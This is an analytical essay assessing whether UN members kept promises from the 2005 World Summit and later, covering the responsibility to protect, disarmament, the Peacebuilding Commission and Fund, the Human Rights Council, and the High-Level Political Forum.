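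Stetten reports that Annan told the leaders they would be "pledged to act if another Rwanda looms", but they had promised less than that. They had written only that they were prepared to act case by case, so a government could decline every case without breaking its word, and any permanent member could still veto action. The Security Council gained no new power, because the Charter already allowed it to authorise force against threats to peace. The change was political, in that a government accused of atrocities could less easily dismiss them as an internal matter.

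The Council reaffirmed the two paragraphs in April 2006, after five months of negotiation. That August it cited them when it approved a UN force for Darfur in western Sudan, one of the clearest cases available for using the new language. But it left the decision to the government responsible by asking for Sudan's consent, and Sudan refused.

The Council responded differently in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were suppressing an uprising in early 2011 and approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution mentioned the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population but not the international community's responsibility to help protect them. Air strikes began two days later.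 NATO soon took command and continued the campaign until after rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Russia, China and others objected that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a campaign to overthrow a government, as did South Africa, which had voted for the resolution. NATO's members answered that civilians remained in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces kept fighting. Both positions have some merit, since the Council set no end point and "all necessary measures" is very broad. Brazil proposed a compromise it called "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how states used such mandates, but it never became a rule.

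People also disagree about the effect on Libyans. Supporters credit the strikes with preventing a massacre in Benghazi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that the intervention had drifted into regime change. Libya later split between rival governments and returned to civil war. No one can observe what Gaddafi would have done to Benghazi without the strikes, so counting later deaths can't settle the disagreement.

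Libya was probably an unusual case from the start, rather than the beginning of a practice that the dispute over the intervention then ended. Gaddafi had few allies, and the Arab League had itself asked for a no-fly zone. The main evidence that the intervention ended support for the responsibility to protect is that Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. But Syria was a Russian ally and hosted a Russian naval base, so Russia might well have vetoed the resolution anyway.

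The Council has referred to the responsibility to protect in dozens of resolutions since, mostly to remind governments of their own duties or in mandates for peacekeepers whom the government had accepted. In 2021 the Assembly made it a standing agenda item, but by 115 votes to 15 with 28 abstentions, whereas in 2005 nobody had asked for a vote. Leaders seem to have created a norm about how governments should treat their own people and how others may talk about it, but not a dependable promise of rescue, which the 2005 wording had never quite offered.

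### Why disarmament disappeared

In early August 2005, the draft had a section with 21 items on disarmament and on stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Nations Remain Split on Disarmament* (2005). Negotiators cut these to seven and then, on the eve of the summit, to none. In the July draft, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *High-level Plenary Meeting of the General Assembly 14-16 September 2005* (2005), leaders also named the spread of these weapons among the dangers facing them. In the final version they recognised only "a whole range of threats".

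Leaders still supported existing agreements on small arms and landmines, as well as a treaty against nuclear terrorism, but they promised nothing about the arsenals of states.

The Los Angeles Times attributed the omission to Washington's insistence. About three weeks before the summit, John Bolton, the new American ambassador, had proposed changes to the draft, 750 of them according to *US Proposed Amendments* (Lewis, 2005). One struck out a call for nuclear states to reaffirm that they would not use nuclear weapons against states without them. Bolton also opposed any mention of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and argued that the real danger was the spread of weapons to new states.

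Arms Control Today assigns responsibility more widely. Egypt and other non-aligned states insisted on including disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opposed calls for every state to join such treaties. The United States made the first cuts and seems to have been the largest obstacle, but by September there may have been no version everyone would accept. With a day to go, UN officials rewrote the whole declaration overnight and told negotiators to accept or reject it as written.

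Annan called the omission "a real disgrace". He blamed the habit of deciding by consensus, which lets a few "spoilers" hold up everyone else, and suggested that the Assembly vote more often. Voting might have saved the section, but the states that own nuclear weapons would have voted against it.

The omission biases the scoring. A declaration scores better when negotiators drop the hardest subject, because a deleted promise cannot be broken. The only reason the 2005 summit has no failed pledge on nuclear weapons is that negotiators dropped the subject.

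### The count

Early verdicts were mixed. Annan wrote within days that the glass was "at least half full", according to UN News' *Annan on UN World Summit outcome* (2005), and saw the most progress in development. Stetten's table from December 2005 has proved more accurate. He correctly saw no movement on weapons of mass destruction or Security Council reform. His main error was to count the promised increase in aid as a success before donors had paid it.

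At the operation level, the 17 promises come out as follows:

| Kind of promise | Kept | Partly kept | Not kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create or replace a body | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Provide money | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a number by a date | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiate a treaty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Amend the Charter | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Review progress | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uphold a principle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** | **6** |

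That is 8 out of 17, or 47 per cent, but the total depends heavily on a few judgements. A strict scorer would fail the Peacebuilding Commission for starting late and exclude the Democracy Fund because it already existed, which leaves 6 out of 16, or 38 per cent. A generous scorer would pass the three partial results, and could also pass the terrorism convention and Security Council reform because leaders promised only "efforts" on both. That would give 13 out of 17, or 76 per cent.

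The rows for each kind are also fragile, because each covers so few promises. Aid could count as money rather than as a number, and the human rights budget as a number rather than as money. Money would then fall to two out of three, and numbers would rise to one out of two.

The pattern across the rows depends less on how each promise is coded. Six of the eight kept promises needed only decisions inside the UN and, for some, voluntary donors. The other two were treaties that negotiators had already been working on. The two Charter deletions count as unkept under any coding, though hardly anyone opposed them in 2005. Whether the UN could act without waiting for national parliaments seems to have mattered more than how controversial the promise was, although the mandate review failed even without needing their approval.

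## A promised new body: the Peacebuilding Commission

Leaders at the 2005 summit promised a Peacebuilding Commission to help countries stay at peace after a war, and wanted it to begin work by 31 December of that year. Kofi Annan had described a "gaping hole" in the UN's machinery, because no part of it was responsible for the years between peacekeeping and development. Jan Eliasson, then President of the General Assembly, said that half the countries emerging from conflict fell back into it within five years and that the Commission's goal must be to reduce that number, according to a news report archived by the Global Policy Forum.

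The Commission is still at work twenty years later, but it is hard to show that it has passed Eliasson's test.

### Founded on time, started late

On 20 December 2005, eleven days before the deadline, the General Assembly and the Security Council founded the Commission by adopting matching resolutions. The Assembly adopted its version, *The Peacebuilding Commission* (2005), without a vote. The Council adopted its version unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Concurrently with General Assembly, Establishes Peacebuilding Commission* (2005).

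The Commission first met on 23 June 2006, nearly six months after the deadline, because governments were still arguing over procedure and seats and did not finish electing the members until May. The United Nations' *Opening Inaugural Session of Peacebuilding Commission, Secretary-General Stresses Importance of Supporting Countries* (2006) counts the deadline as met because the resolutions passed in time. Leaders had asked for the work to begin by then, so this is a generous reading, but a six-month delay matters little over twenty years.

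### An adviser with few takers

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1645 (2005)*, the Commission brings governments, donors and lenders together, proposes recovery strategies, and tries to keep international attention on a country for longer. It cannot send troops or impose a plan. When the Security Council is already dealing with a conflict, the Commission's main purpose is to advise the Council "at its request". The resolution only "invites" other UN bodies and lenders to act on the Commission's advice.

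The main committee has 31 member governments: seven each from the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly, five of the UN's largest funders, and five of its largest suppliers of troops and police. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1646 (2005)* gives that council's five permanent members standing seats. The committee decides by consensus, so any one of the 31 can block a recommendation before it reaches anyone who could act on it.

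The Commission did most of its early work in separate groups, one for each country on its agenda. Each group included the country's government, its neighbours, donors and lenders. Burundi and Sierra Leone were the first to join the agenda, in June 2006. Guinea-Bissau followed eighteen months later, the Central African Republic in mid-2008, Liberia in 2010 and Guinea in 2011.

In Sierra Leone, the Commission first tried to write its own peacebuilding strategy, although the country already had several plans for politics, security and development. After a long dispute among UN bodies and donors, everyone settled on a single government plan, the "agenda for change". Much the same happened in Burundi. The Commission still drew up separate strategies with Guinea-Bissau and the Central African Republic, whose governments had even fewer officials available to work on them.

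A Peacebuilding Support Office in the Secretariat serves the Commission. The founding resolution asked the Secretary-General to set up the office "from within existing resources", and it was short of staff from the start. It put most of its effort into servicing meetings, which left little time to study why wars recur.

### The Peacebuilding Fund

The Secretary-General's Peacebuilding Fund, the other part of the 2005 package, pays for projects. By mid-2010 it had allocated $114 million to the first four countries on the Commission's agenda, including $40 million to Burundi and $37 million to Sierra Leone. The Fund supported some 32 countries in its first ten years, while only six ever joined the Commission's formal agenda.

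The founding resolution made the Fund depend on voluntary contributions. Between 2020 and 1 June 2026, its eleven largest donors committed about $923 million, according to figures on the United Nations' *Fund* page. That is roughly $140 million a year. Germany and the Netherlands account for more than two fifths of the total. For comparison, UN peacekeeping cost around $8 billion in 2015.

In 2015 a group of experts proposed giving the Fund assessed contributions equal to 1 per cent of the UN's budget for peace operations, or at least $80 million a year. In December 2023 the Assembly approved $50 million a year, starting in 2025. By the end of 2025 the UN had transferred only $6 million because it was short of cash, according to the Global Observatory's *UN Peacebuilding Week* (2026). Voluntary contributions and the number of donors had meanwhile been falling for three years. The 2023 decision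 was a success as a formal act, but the Fund received only 12 per cent of the first year's money on time.

### Four reviews

The founding resolution called for a review after five years, and governments have held one about every five years since. The reviews have often been frank but have changed rather little.

The ambassadors of Ireland, Mexico and South Africa led the 2010 review of the Commission. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 19 July 2010 from the Permanent Representatives* (2010), they wrote that if the Commission had succeeded, more countries would have asked to join its agenda, its results on the ground would have been clearer, and it would have worked more closely with the Security Council. They concluded that it had not met this standard. Some had feared in 2005 that applications would overwhelm the Commission, but only four countries had joined its agenda by 2010.

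The ambassadors recommended more staff and influence for the Support Office, and a lighter form of engagement for countries that did not want a full group of their own. The UN General Assembly responded with the six short paragraphs of *Review of the United Nations peacebuilding architecture* (2010). It asked UN bodies to take the recommendations forward "within their mandates and as appropriate", told the Commission to report on progress, and called for another review in five years.

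That review was harsher. Its seven experts wrote in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 29 June 2015 from the Chair* (2015) that the hopes of 2005 had "if anything, further waned", and that relatively little had come of the 2010 recommendations. They placed the Commission in "a sort of no-man's land", with few bodies eager for its advice. But they did not blame the Commission alone. In their view, governments treated peacebuilding as an afterthought and let the UN's departments work separately, and a small advisory body could hardly have fixed this.

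In April 2016 the Assembly and the Council adopted the experts' broader idea of "sustaining peace", which covers preventing wars as well as recovering from them. This was probably the largest policy change from any of the four reviews. It widened the subjects the Commission could discuss, but the Commission remained an advisory body that worked by consensus.

The 2020 review produced very little. Its twin resolutions, dated 21 December 2020 in the United Nations' *About the 2025 Review of the UN Peacebuilding Architecture*, had five operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that contain decisions). The Global Observatory's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Review of the UN Peacebuilding Architecture* (2025) describes the resolutions as essentially a technical rollover of the 2016 text, which many governments still thought adequate and did not want to reopen.

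Governments negotiated for most of 2025. Egypt and Slovenia, which led the talks, put three drafts under silence procedure within a week, and at least one government objected each time, according to Security Council Report's *Twin Resolutions on the 2025 Peacebuilding Architecture Review* (2025). On 26 November the Assembly adopted resolution 80/11 and the Council adopted resolution 2805, again without opposition.

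These texts have 31 operative paragraphs and, by the Global Observatory's count, at least 44 actions for the Commission, the Secretariat, governments and others. They call for the Commission to have a predictable programme of work and to follow up regularly on its own decisions. But several provisions only repeat existing mandates, and the texts use the phrase "within existing resources" ten times, at a time when the Support Office was already losing staff. The extra length is therefore weak evidence of extra commitment.

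The United States and China opposed naming the Pact for the Future, which leaders had adopted 14 months earlier, so the resolutions refer instead to "provisions adopted at the Summit of the Future". Negotiators removed a reference to the $50 million a year for the Fund. They also dropped a provision that the Security Council should be specific when it asks for the Commission's advice. The provision would have addressed a weakness that reviewers had been describing since 2010.

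The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Peacebuilding and Sustaining Peace* (2025), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and campaigners, concludes that the resolutions do not fundamentally change the Commission's mandate. The governments that limited the Commission in 2005 also decide by consensus how to respond to each review. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 5 September as International Day of World's Indigenous Women* (2025), Norway's delegate complained after the 2025 adoption that governments had not agreed on concrete ways to improve the Commission's working methods, and warned that consensus should not become "a brake on joint ambitions".

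One new promise in the resolutions, to hold an annual "peacebuilding week", was easy to keep. The first took place in June 2026, with more than 50 events in New York. The next full review is due in 2030.

### The American withdrawal

The United States voted for resolution 2805, but told the Council that the Fund should rely mainly on voluntary contributions. Six weeks later, on 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both the Commission and the Fund. Both are among the 66 organisations listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), as is the UN Democracy Fund. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part or pay "to the extent permitted by law". CSIS's *Opting Out* reports that the United States had already done so in many cases.

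The order does not cancel the seat that resolution 1646 reserves for the United States, so a later president could probably send a delegate back without anyone's approval. The direct loss to the Fund looks modest, because the United States was not among its eleven largest donors. Unpaid American dues probably do more harm, since the UN's shortage of cash held up most of the Fund's assessed money.

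### Whether countries relapsed less

The record of the six countries on the agenda is mixed:

| Country | Joined the agenda | What happened afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone | 2006 | No return to civil war |
| Burundi | 2006 | Political violence from 2015, but no return to civil war |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2007 | Military coups in 2012 and 2025 |
| Central African Republic | 2008 | Civil war from late 2012 |
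| Liberia | 2010 | No return to civil war |
| Guinea | 2011 | Military coup in 2021 |

Guinea had not had a recent civil war. Of the other five, only the Central African Republic returned to full-scale civil war within five years of joining. One in five is well below Eliasson's figure of half, but the sample is tiny. Even if each country had a 50 per cent chance of relapse, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that no more than one of the five relapsed. Later estimates of the general relapse rate were also below half, which narrows the gap.

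The 2015 experts studied five countries, three of them on the Commission's agenda. Of those three, Sierra Leone had stayed at peace but the Central African Republic had relapsed into conflict. Of the two not on the agenda, Timor-Leste had built resilient institutions, while South Sudan had descended into war in December 2013. The studies were brief and designed to draw lessons rather than measure the Commission's effect, but they contain no obvious sign that being on the agenda made the difference.

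Burundi is the hardest case to interpret. The Commission helped set up a permanent forum for political dialogue there and end a deadlock over the country's funding from the International Monetary Fund. In 2015, President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to stand for a third term led to protests, a failed coup and a violent crackdown. Hundreds of people died and about 400,000 fled the country.

Writing in the middle of this crisis, the United Nations experts noted that the violence had stayed political and had not become mass killing between ethnic groups, and they gave part of the credit to institutions from the Arusha peace agreement. That assessment has largely held up, but the agreement dates from 2000, before the Commission existed, so the Commission can claim only a small share of the credit. By the time of the crisis, Burundi had been on the Commission's agenda for nine years, yet the experts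 found that the UN's team there had lost much of its relevance, partly because it did not contest the government's claim that the team had no mandate to raise political issues.

A larger sample would not remove selection bias, because countries did not join at random. Some governments told the ambassadors in 2010 that they stayed away because a place on the agenda could make them look dysfunctional or would bring too much paperwork. Others believed, wrongly, that they would lose their peacekeepers. The governments that joined may therefore have been unusually willing to accept help. Timing also makes the Commission's record look better than it is. Sierra Leone's war had ended four years before it joined and Liberia's seven years before, so both had already survived a dangerous period without the Commission.

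Selection can also make the Commission look less effective than it is. Guinea-Bissau and the Central African Republic were less stable when they joined than the first two countries were, and would probably have done worse than average under any arrangement. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

A better test would compare agenda countries with the roughly 26 others that had received money from the Fund by 2015. This would help separate the Commission's effect from the Fund's, although governments would still have chosen whether to join the agenda. Individual projects are easier to evaluate, and in June 2026 the UN published an impact evaluation of the Fund's investments on the border between Mali and Niger. Good results there would support the Fund but provide little evidence about the Commission.

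### Defenders and critics

The Commission's defenders point to cases where it seems to have helped. It supported the peaceful election in Sierra Leone in 2007, and politically backed the UN's representative there when he led talks between the parties after violence in March 2009. In May 2007 it co-sponsored a donor meeting on Burundi that produced pledges of more aid. In 2014 and 2015 it drew attention to the damage Ebola was doing to West African economies. Defenders can also argue that an advisory body is cheap, and that small countries with few powerful friends have nowhere else to get this kind of sustained attention. More governments have been using it recently, including some that have never joined the formal agenda.

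Critics reply that hardly anyone with power acts on the Commission's advice. The experts found that its dealings with the Security Council were more formal than substantive, and that the international lenders it was meant to bring in generally didn't find its country meetings useful enough to follow closely. In a survey they cite, only 20 per cent of respondents thought the Commission was performing effectively. According to the Global Observatory, none of the six candidates for Secretary-General mentioned peacebuilding when they answered questions from the Assembly in 2026, even when governments raised it.

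These positions are more compatible than they sound. The Commission has probably been useful in a few small countries where the government wanted help and the group had an energetic chair, but it has had little influence over the Council, the lenders or the rest of the UN. Much of this was predictable from resolution 1645, which in December 2005 limited the Commission to giving advice, required consensus among 31 governments and provided no new money for staff. Twenty years of reviews have left all three limits largely in place.

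## A promised replacement: the Human Rights Council

The Human Rights Council was the other large body that leaders promised in 2005. Its record is easier to judge than the Peacebuilding Commission's because researchers can compare it with that of the body it replaced, the Commission on Human Rights, which had done much the same work since 1946.

### What was wrong with the Commission

The Commission, which had 53 member governments by the end, met in Geneva to debate human rights and pass resolutions about particular countries and subjects. It drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and several of the main treaties, and built a network of independent experts who investigate abuses. By 2005 its reputation was very poor. Annan, in *Excerpt from Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform*, complained that states had joined "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". Libya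 chaired the Commission in 2003, and Sudan won another term in 2004 while its forces were attacking civilians in Darfur.

The Commission also ordinarily met for only six weeks a year, in March and April (Human Rights Watch, 2005), so a crisis that began in May might wait until the following spring.

But governments never agreed on what was wrong with the Commission. Western states mostly blamed its members. Cuba blamed "political manipulation" by the United States and the European Union, which it said used the Commission to condemn poor countries unjustly. In UN News' *Old and new challenges for the Human Rights Council* (2026), a British diplomat who attended the Council's first session says people still disagree about what the Commission's failings were. This matters for scoring because one government may see a change as a repair while another sees it as more of the same problem.

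### From four paragraphs to a design

The text that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2005 has four short paragraphs on the Council. In them, leaders resolved to create it and said it should address violations of human rights, "including gross and systematic violations". They left its size, membership, powers and working methods to talks led by the Assembly's President, Jan Eliasson, and did not mention closing the Commission. The promise was therefore easy to keep formally, since almost any body called the Human Rights Council would have met it.

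The talks took five months. On 15 March 2006 the Assembly adopted resolution 60/251 by 170 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Establishes New Human Rights Council by Vote* (2006). The United States asked for the vote and then voted against the text with Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau. Its ambassador, John Bolton, argued that the new rules would not keep abusive governments out. Annan had wanted members to be elected by two thirds of the votes cast, but negotiators settled on an absolute majority of the Assembly, which was then 96 votes.

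The table compares the Commission with the design in the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006):

| | Commission | Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 53 | 47 |
| Who elects them | The 54 members of the Economic and Social Council | All UN members, by secret ballot |
| Limit on terms | None | No third term in a row |
| Suspension of a member | Not possible | By two thirds of those voting, for gross and systematic violations |
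| Regular meetings | Six weeks a year | At least ten weeks, in three or more sessions |
| Special session | Needs a majority of members | Needs one third of members |
| Review of every state's record | None | Universal Periodic Review |

The resolution sets no test for membership. Governments "shall take into account" a candidate's human rights record and its pledges when they vote, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can check whether they do.

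The Council first met on 19 June 2006, about three months before the summit's deadline. It settled most of its remaining rules a year later in *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007).

The promise of more frequent meetings is the easiest to check, and the Council has kept it. In its summer session of 2026, it considered more than 60 reports and adopted 28 resolutions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The United Nations Human Rights Council held its sixty-second regular session* (2026). It held more than 35 special sessions in its first twenty years, compared with the Commission's five in sixty years. The Council can therefore respond to a crisis faster, though a special session may produce only a resolution.

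### Whether the members improved

The first election, in May 2006, went fairly well. Human Rights Watch (2006) called the new membership a "substantial improvement" and noted that the new procedures had discouraged some of the worst abusers from standing. UN Watch, a campaign group often hostile to the Council, was less impressed. Using ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, it found that 47 per cent of the Council's first members were not "Free", compared with 55 per cent of the last Commission.

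*Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council Produce a Better "Jury"?* (Chilton and Golan-Vilella, 2016) provides the most careful comparison. It uses a score that combines thirteen sources on government repression and runs from about -3 (worst) to 3 (best). Moldova and Greece differed by about 0.5 in 2010. Between 1998 and 2005, members of the Commission scored on average 0.57 lower than other UN members. Between 2006 and 2013, members of the Council scored 0.37 lower. The reform seems to have closed about a third of the gap, but members still had worse records on average than other states.

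Comparing averages before and after can't prove that the new rules caused the change. But the improvement is more impressive than it looks, because it came even though the Western group, which has the best scores, went from 10 of 53 seats to 7 of 47.

The remaining gap is largest in the Asia-Pacific group, where members scored 0.93 lower than the region's other states. China has won a seat six times, while many small Pacific island states with good records lack the diplomats to serve. In Africa, members had slightly better records than non-members.

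Some of the early gain may not have lasted. Freedom House counted 22 Free countries among 46 members in an article, apparently from 2018, that Human Rights Voices reprinted. The other 52 per cent were not rated Free, a share closer to the last Commission's than to the first Council's.

The most likely reason is that elections stopped offering a choice. Under the Commission, regional groups often put forward only as many candidates as they had seats, and the reformers hoped that electing each member individually would end the practice. In 2006, four of the five regional groups put forward more candidates than seats. From 2007 to 2012, this happened in only 10 of 30 regional elections, according to Chilton and Golan-Vilella's figures. No region did so in 2025 or 2026. All 15 candidates in October 2026 ran unopposed, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council*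 (2026), and Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries to top UN body* (2026) reports that campaigners objected to the poor records of some winners. One of the 15 was Burundi, elected a year after the Council extended the mandate of its own investigator into abuses there.

Contested elections do seem to produce better members. Chilton and Golan-Vilella found that the winners usually had better scores than the losers. More recently, Saudi Arabia lost contested elections in 2020 and 2024, and Russia lost one in 2023. The Assembly can choose better members, but the regional groups usually agree on their candidates beforehand.

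### Two suspensions

The Assembly has suspended two Council members in twenty years. On 1 March 2011 it suspended Libya by consensus, two weeks after Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters. Libya had won its seat less than a year earlier with 155 votes. The Assembly restored its membership that November, after Gaddafi's fall.

The vote on Russia was closer. On 7 April 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Abstentions do not count in calculating the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed easily, but 93 votes would not have been enough to elect a member. Cuba's ambassador had warned in 2006 that fewer countries could remove a member than it took to elect one.

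The power to suspend members is therefore real, and the Commission had no equivalent. But the Assembly has used it only against one government with almost no allies left and another that had invaded its neighbour, so it probably does little to deter ordinary repression by other members.

### Selectivity and Israel

Resolution 60/251 also promised "universality, objectivity and non-selectivity", meaning that the Council should judge similar abuses alike whoever commits them. Most academic studies find little improvement. Freedman (2011), in *The UN Human Rights Council*, concluded after examining the early sessions that the Commission's problems had hardly changed. Hug (2016), in *Dealing with human rights in international organizations*, compared 17 years of votes in the two bodies and found largely the same lines of conflict, with slightly more polarisation in the Council. Because the Council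 adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, voting studies describe its disputes better than its routine work.

Some democracies have also moved closer to autocracies in Council votes. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025), in *The Backsliding Bloc*, studied votes and sponsorship in the Council from 2006 to 2023. They looked at "backsliders", countries that still hold real elections but whose leaders have weakened courts, the press or other checks on their power. These countries have become significantly more likely to vote with autocracies and against Western states on the most contentious and intrusive resolutions. A Council with more elected governments would therefore not necessarily be tougher on abuses.

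The clearest example is the October 2022 vote on Xinjiang. The UN's human rights office had just reported serious violations by China against the Uyghurs and other Muslims there. Western members proposed only that the Council hold a debate on the report, and lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Senegal and Bolivia voted against, and India, Brazil and Argentina abstained.

Israel gets the opposite treatment. Since 2007 the Council's permanent agenda has included an item on Palestine and other occupied Arab territories, and no other situation has its own item. The Commission's agenda had a similar item. In late 2025 Israel's delegate told the Assembly that the Council had condemned her country in more than 100 resolutions, according to the United Nations' *Human Rights Council President Presents Report*.

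Defenders of the item reply that the occupation is unusually long and the abuses are serious. That could justify many resolutions, so the number alone doesn't prove bias. The permanent item is harder to justify, because it guarantees a debate at every regular session whatever has happened, while an attempt to hold one on Xinjiang failed. The promise on selectivity looks largely unkept.

### The Universal Periodic Review

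The Universal Periodic Review was the Council's main answer to this complaint. Every UN member, including the most powerful, goes through it about every four and a half years. The government submits a report on itself, and the UN's human rights office adds two more, one drawn from UN sources and one from campaign groups and other outsiders. Other governments then question its delegation for three and a half hours and make recommendations. The government must say which recommendations it accepts and which it "notes", which is a polite way of refusing them.

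Participation was the review's main success. All 193 UN members took part in each of the first three rounds, which ran from 2008 to 2022. Israel stayed away in January 2013 but attended that October. Few other voluntary UN procedures have come close to this level of participation.

Governments accept roughly three quarters of the recommendations, but acceptance is weak evidence of change because they can choose the easy ones, such as requests to "continue efforts". Edward McMahon, a political scientist who graded recommendations by how much action they would require, found that governments accepted the vaguer ones more readily.

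UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the reviews, produced the best-known figure on action. In 2014 it published assessments of 165 countries, made about halfway to their next review and based on reports from governments, campaign groups and others. It concluded that governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of recommendations. This is encouraging, but the reviews' true effect is probably a good deal smaller. The figure depends on who replied and how they judged partial progress, and some governments would have taken the same steps anyway.

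Politics also shapes the reviews. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed tens of thousands of recommendations and found that governments went easier on their strategic partners. But governments were also more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties to them. Friendly reviewers may therefore achieve more than their mild language suggests. They are likely to achieve less where they have stopped asking for anything difficult. Meyerrose and Nooruddin compared the wording states used in the reviews and found that backsliding democracies increasingly sound like one another and like autocracies.

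The record of full participation has ended. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, and Nicaragua has stopped cooperating with the process, according to CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain*. These are only two of 193 states, but the procedure relies on governments feeling that they can't refuse, and campaigners fear that others will follow.

### What the investigations produced

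The Council can also appoint commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, which interview victims, collect evidence and report in public. They cannot arrest anyone or force a government to let them in.

Their strongest result so far concerns Myanmar. The Council sent a fact-finding mission in 2017, and in 2018 the mission called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Council then set up a permanent office to prepare evidence for trials. Gambia relied heavily on the mission's findings when it took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice in 2019. The court cited them in January 2020, when it ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya. The Council's resolution thus contributed to a binding court order, although the order did not bring Rohingya refugees home.

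The inquiry on North Korea had less effect. It reported in 2014 that the government was committing crimes against humanity. The Security Council discussed the findings that December but never referred the case to the International Criminal Court. China or Russia could have vetoed a referral.

Governments can also end an inquiry that troubles them. In October 2021, after heavy lobbying by Saudi Arabia, 21 members voted against renewing the Council's investigation of the war in Yemen, and it closed. Two years later, Ethiopia lobbied successfully against the Council's inquiry into Ethiopia. An investigation's survival seems to depend at least as much on the target's allies as on the evidence.

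The Council is still willing to start new investigations. In October 2025 it created a body to gather evidence of crimes committed in Afghanistan by all sides, including the Taliban and international forces. Syria's new government has praised the Council for investigating the previous government.

### Withdrawals and cuts

American membership in the Council has depended on who was president. The United States did not seek a seat in 2006, joined in 2009, and won another term for 2017 to 2019. Lagon and Kaminski (2016) argued just after that election that American membership could reduce the Council's bias against Israel. President Trump withdrew the United States in June 2018, citing that bias. It returned for 2022 to 2024, and in February 2025 Trump ordered an end to American participation. The Council has continued after each American departure, but with fewer votes for investigating China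 or Russia.

The cash shortage is probably the more serious problem. Human rights receive only around 5 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and CIVICUS Lens reports that the plan for 2026 cut their resources by 15 per cent and their posts by 18 per cent. The Council has shortened its sessions, merged some experts' mandates and cut back on interpretation. In February 2025 it ordered an inquiry on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had not started by that autumn because it had no money. In July 2025 the Council asked the UN's human rights office to assess which Council-ordered activities were still feasible, according to UN Geneva (2025).

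### The 2026 status review

The Council is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, which can therefore change or abolish it by resolution. Annan had left open whether it should be a principal organ, like the Security Council. The founding resolution required the Assembly to review the Council's status within five years. In 2011 the Assembly postponed the question for another ten to fifteen years, which set a deadline of June 2026.

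Ireland and Senegal led the talks. On 6 July 2026 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/287 without a vote, keeping the Council as a subsidiary body and postponing the next review to between 2036 and 2041. In the debate, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, the European Union and Uruguay said they would have preferred to make the Council a principal organ. China and the African states welcomed the decision. Russia joined the consensus but rejected two introductory paragraphs that it considered outside the review's mandate.

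*States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary* (2026), by ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, called the result a missed opportunity. But in March ISHR had signed a letter, published by Human Rights Watch as *Civil society views on the 2026 review of the status* (2026), that described promotion by June as unlikely because it would require amending the Charter. The letter proposed the same ten-to-fifteen-year delay if promotion failed. It also asked governments to keep the review narrow, since a wider one might have let hostile states weaken the Council's investigations. An uneventful review was therefore close to the best outcome the Council's supporters could realistically expect.

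The review clause led governments to take up the question twice, but they postponed it both times. Several improvements that ISHR still wants would not need a Charter amendment. Regional groups could offer more candidates than seats at the next election, in 2027, without anyone else's permission.

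## A promised review forum: Rio+20 and the High-Level Political Forum

At the Rio+20 conference in June 2012, governments promised to create a body whose main job would be to check whether they were keeping their other promises. That body, the High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, has met every year since 2013, and nearly every country has reported to it at least once. There is much less evidence that the reports change what governments do. Two other promises from the conference had larger results, one leading to the Sustainable Development Goals and the other to a binding treaty on marine life.

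### The Commission on Sustainable Development

The forum replaced the Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments created after the 1992 Earth Summit to follow up Agenda 21, the summit's long action plan. The Commission had 53 member governments and met in New York for two or three weeks a year. It gave campaigners, businesses and scientists more of a say than most UN bodies, and its early talks on forests led to a separate UN forum on that subject.

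By 2012 few governments defended the Commission on Sustainable Development. Environment ministers attended, but the finance and planning ministers who controlled the money mostly stayed away. The 2007 and 2011 sessions were each supposed to end two years of work with agreed policies, but both ended without an agreed text. According to IISD, governments sent the Commission 405 national reports between 2004 and 2011, about 50 a year, but these varied so much in method that nobody could compare countries directly.

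### A firm verb and a vague mandate

In the United Nations' *The future we want*, the outcome text of Rio+20, leaders "decide" to establish a "universal intergovernmental high-level political forum" and to close the Commission later. They wanted the forum to first meet at the start of the Assembly's 68th session, in September 2013. They were much less definite about its work, listing twelve things it "could" do. Negotiators had dropped stronger ideas, including a Sustainable Development Council and a High Commissioner for Future Generations. Leaders only invited the Secretary-General to write a report on future generations.

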